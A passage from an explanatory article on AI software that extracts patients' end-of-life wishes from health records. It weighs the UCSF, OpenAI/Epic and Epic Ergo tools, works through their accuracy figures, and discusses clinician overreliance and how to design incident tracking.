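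The September note would have been most useful when it was written, because software could then have alerted the oncologist that a patient with a "No CPR" form wanted to talk about it. Ruth could have settled the question weeks before the emergency.

### What the doctor needs to see

A screen that supports these decisions needs to keep orders separate from extracted statements so that nobody confuses the two. It should show each statement with its stored details, including the quotation, any conditions, the speaker, the author and the date of the conversation. It also needs a link that opens the note at that passage, and a label if software selected or wrote the text.

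Conflicting statements should appear side by side, as in Ruth's June record. The screen should also show what the software searched. "No statement found in typed notes up to 1 October; scanned documents not searched" is much safer than "No wishes recorded".

UCSF's design includes several of these features. The software would copy passages word for word, label them as AI-generated and link to the original note. It would warn clinicians to read that note before making a decision or talking with the family. Clinicians would still have to confirm the patient's wishes and write any DNR order themselves. The most recent passages would appear first, so their order would depend on whether the software uses the date of the note or the date of the conversation.

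Hospitals in the United States may have to put such requirements into their contracts. *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the federal office that sets certification standards for health records published a rule on 28 October 2026 removing two sets of requirements for decision-support tools, one on risk management and one on "source attributes", which describe how a tool was developed and tested. Without source attributes, a hospital has less information for comparing products, although they never guaranteed a quotation beside each answer.

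### The burden of asking again

Asking every patient about every old preference would be hard on patients and staff. One commenter on UCSF's proposal wrote that patients hate repeating themselves on uncomfortable subjects. Another described countless hours spent piecing together the wishes of people who could no longer take part in the conversation. Palliative Care News quotes Nico Nortjé, who leads clinical ethics at MD Anderson Cancer Center, on intensive care clinicians who had to make "very high-stakes decisions" without understanding what the patient would want. If a patient can't speak and has no surrogate, one sentence retrieved from the notes may be the only evidence of their wishes.

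But a confidently worded summary can make a necessary conversation seem redundant. Desh Mohan, the chief medical officer of Koda Health, told Palliative Care News that it is a misconception to see this as a documentation problem. He said a conversation has to happen at the right moment, and everyone has to keep the same understanding of it as circumstances change. His company sells advance care planning technology, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals see the problem. Still, Ruth's record supports his point, because the nurse documented her doubts accurately and nobody followed them up.

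A good note can shorten the next conversation without replacing it. A patient can answer "In June you said you'd accept the ventilator for five days. Is that still right?" more easily than "What are your goals of care?" Software can also limit its prompts to decisions that are likely to arise soon. If Ruth came in for a routine scan, her September remark would be a reason to arrange a talk with the oncologist, but not for the scan technician to ask about CPR.

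### Tools in use and what their makers have tested

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that hospitals could connect ChatGPT for Healthcare to Epic's record system. Clinicians can ask questions about a patient's record, and the tool can show the chart evidence behind its answers. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports an evaluation in which physicians gave 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses. On average they rated 99.1 percent of the responses as safe. The lowest score was 97.9 percent, for reviewing medication history and safety.

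These results come from OpenAI, and the uses named in the article don't include finding goals of care or code status. Many uses had a perfect score, but each had only about 160 ratings on average, so the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 2 percent. At that rate, a tool that answered one question about code status for each of 10,000 patients would give about 200 unsafe answers.

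UCSF Health is a pilot partner, and its chief executive says that front-line teams are helping to validate the tool in practice. Epic pointed out that the connection uses freely available interfaces, so it is not by itself evidence that Epic has tested the tool's answers.

Epic has also announced its own tool, Ergo Visit, which summarises information from the record for outpatient visits. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to use it and that five physicians elsewhere took part in a pilot. The article describes a product launch and gives no accuracy figures.

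Providence's detector, by contrast, has published accuracy figures, but Providence adjusted it for tracking documentation and not for finding one patient's wishes.

UCSF's own project is closer to what a bedside doctor needs, but its 2025 proposal contains no results. The hospital already has a template phrase and a note title that send planning notes to a central place in the record, but fewer than 5 percent of its surgical clinicians use them despite years of training. The proposed AI model would search all notes every day and add what it found to the same place.

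The team expects sensitivity and specificity of at least 95 percent for DNR/DNI status because the model will copy text instead of summarising it. But a model can copy a passage exactly and still assign the wrong status, as with the note about Ruth's sister.

Even 95 percent sensitivity and specificity would not be good enough to set a code status. The team assumes that 15 percent of hospital patients are DNR/DNI. Among 1,000 patients, the model would correctly identify about 143 of them, miss seven or eight, and wrongly label about 43 others as DNR/DNI. Nearly a quarter of the patients it labelled DNR/DNI would not have made that choice. UCSF's decision not to create orders automatically is important because a doctor who opens each note could catch those errors.

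The team plans to judge success partly by how many more discussions appear in the central place. That number will rise as soon as the software starts copying passages there, whether or not patients get better care. The team will also ask 20 patients whether the documentation matches their preferences. This is a much better test, but the sample is very small. If 5 percent of patients had a wrong entry, there would be a 36 percent chance that the sample included none of them.

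### Time saved, checking and harm

The time savings described earlier are mostly for researchers reviewing charts and may not apply to a doctor with one sick patient. UCSF plans to compare its tool with keyword searches and manual chart review. But UCSF says in its proposal that manual searching isn't practical in a crisis, so the comparison could count time that no doctor would have spent as time saved by the tool.

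If a study measures only time, a tool can also look better when doctors check its output less. Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to search a record by hand, 20 seconds to read a summary, and another minute to check the source notes. The summary saves 3 minutes 40 seconds if the doctor checks the notes and 4 minutes 40 seconds if not.

Overreliance means accepting an answer without checking it closely enough to catch a mistake. The evaluations of OpenAI's tool and Providence's detector measured output quality but did not report how often clinicians checked the output. Better accuracy could make overreliance worse. If 99.1 percent of answers are safe, a doctor who reads ten a day will see an unsafe one about every 11 days, and after many good answers in a row, the doctor has little reason to keep opening the links.

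The National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026), a pair of webinars scheduled for October, lists as one topic what may be "missed or distorted" when AI interprets clinical documentation. Before introducing a tool, a hospital could investigate this by giving some doctors invented records with AI summaries, some containing a planted error like the one in Ruth's record, and giving other doctors the same records without summaries. Comparing the two groups' decisions would show whether the summaries prevent more mistakes than they cause. Once the tool is in use, the hospital can log how often staff open the source notes.

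There appears to be no public report of a patient being resuscitated against their wishes, or denied treatment they wanted, because software extracted their goals of care incorrectly. This is only slightly reassuring, because few hospitals are known to use such tools at the bedside, and someone writing an incident report might blame the doctor who acted on a wrong summary without mentioning the software. A hospital should store what the software displayed, which version produced it and which passages it used, so that such cases can be traced. Its incident form should also include a question about whether staff relied on AI-generated text.
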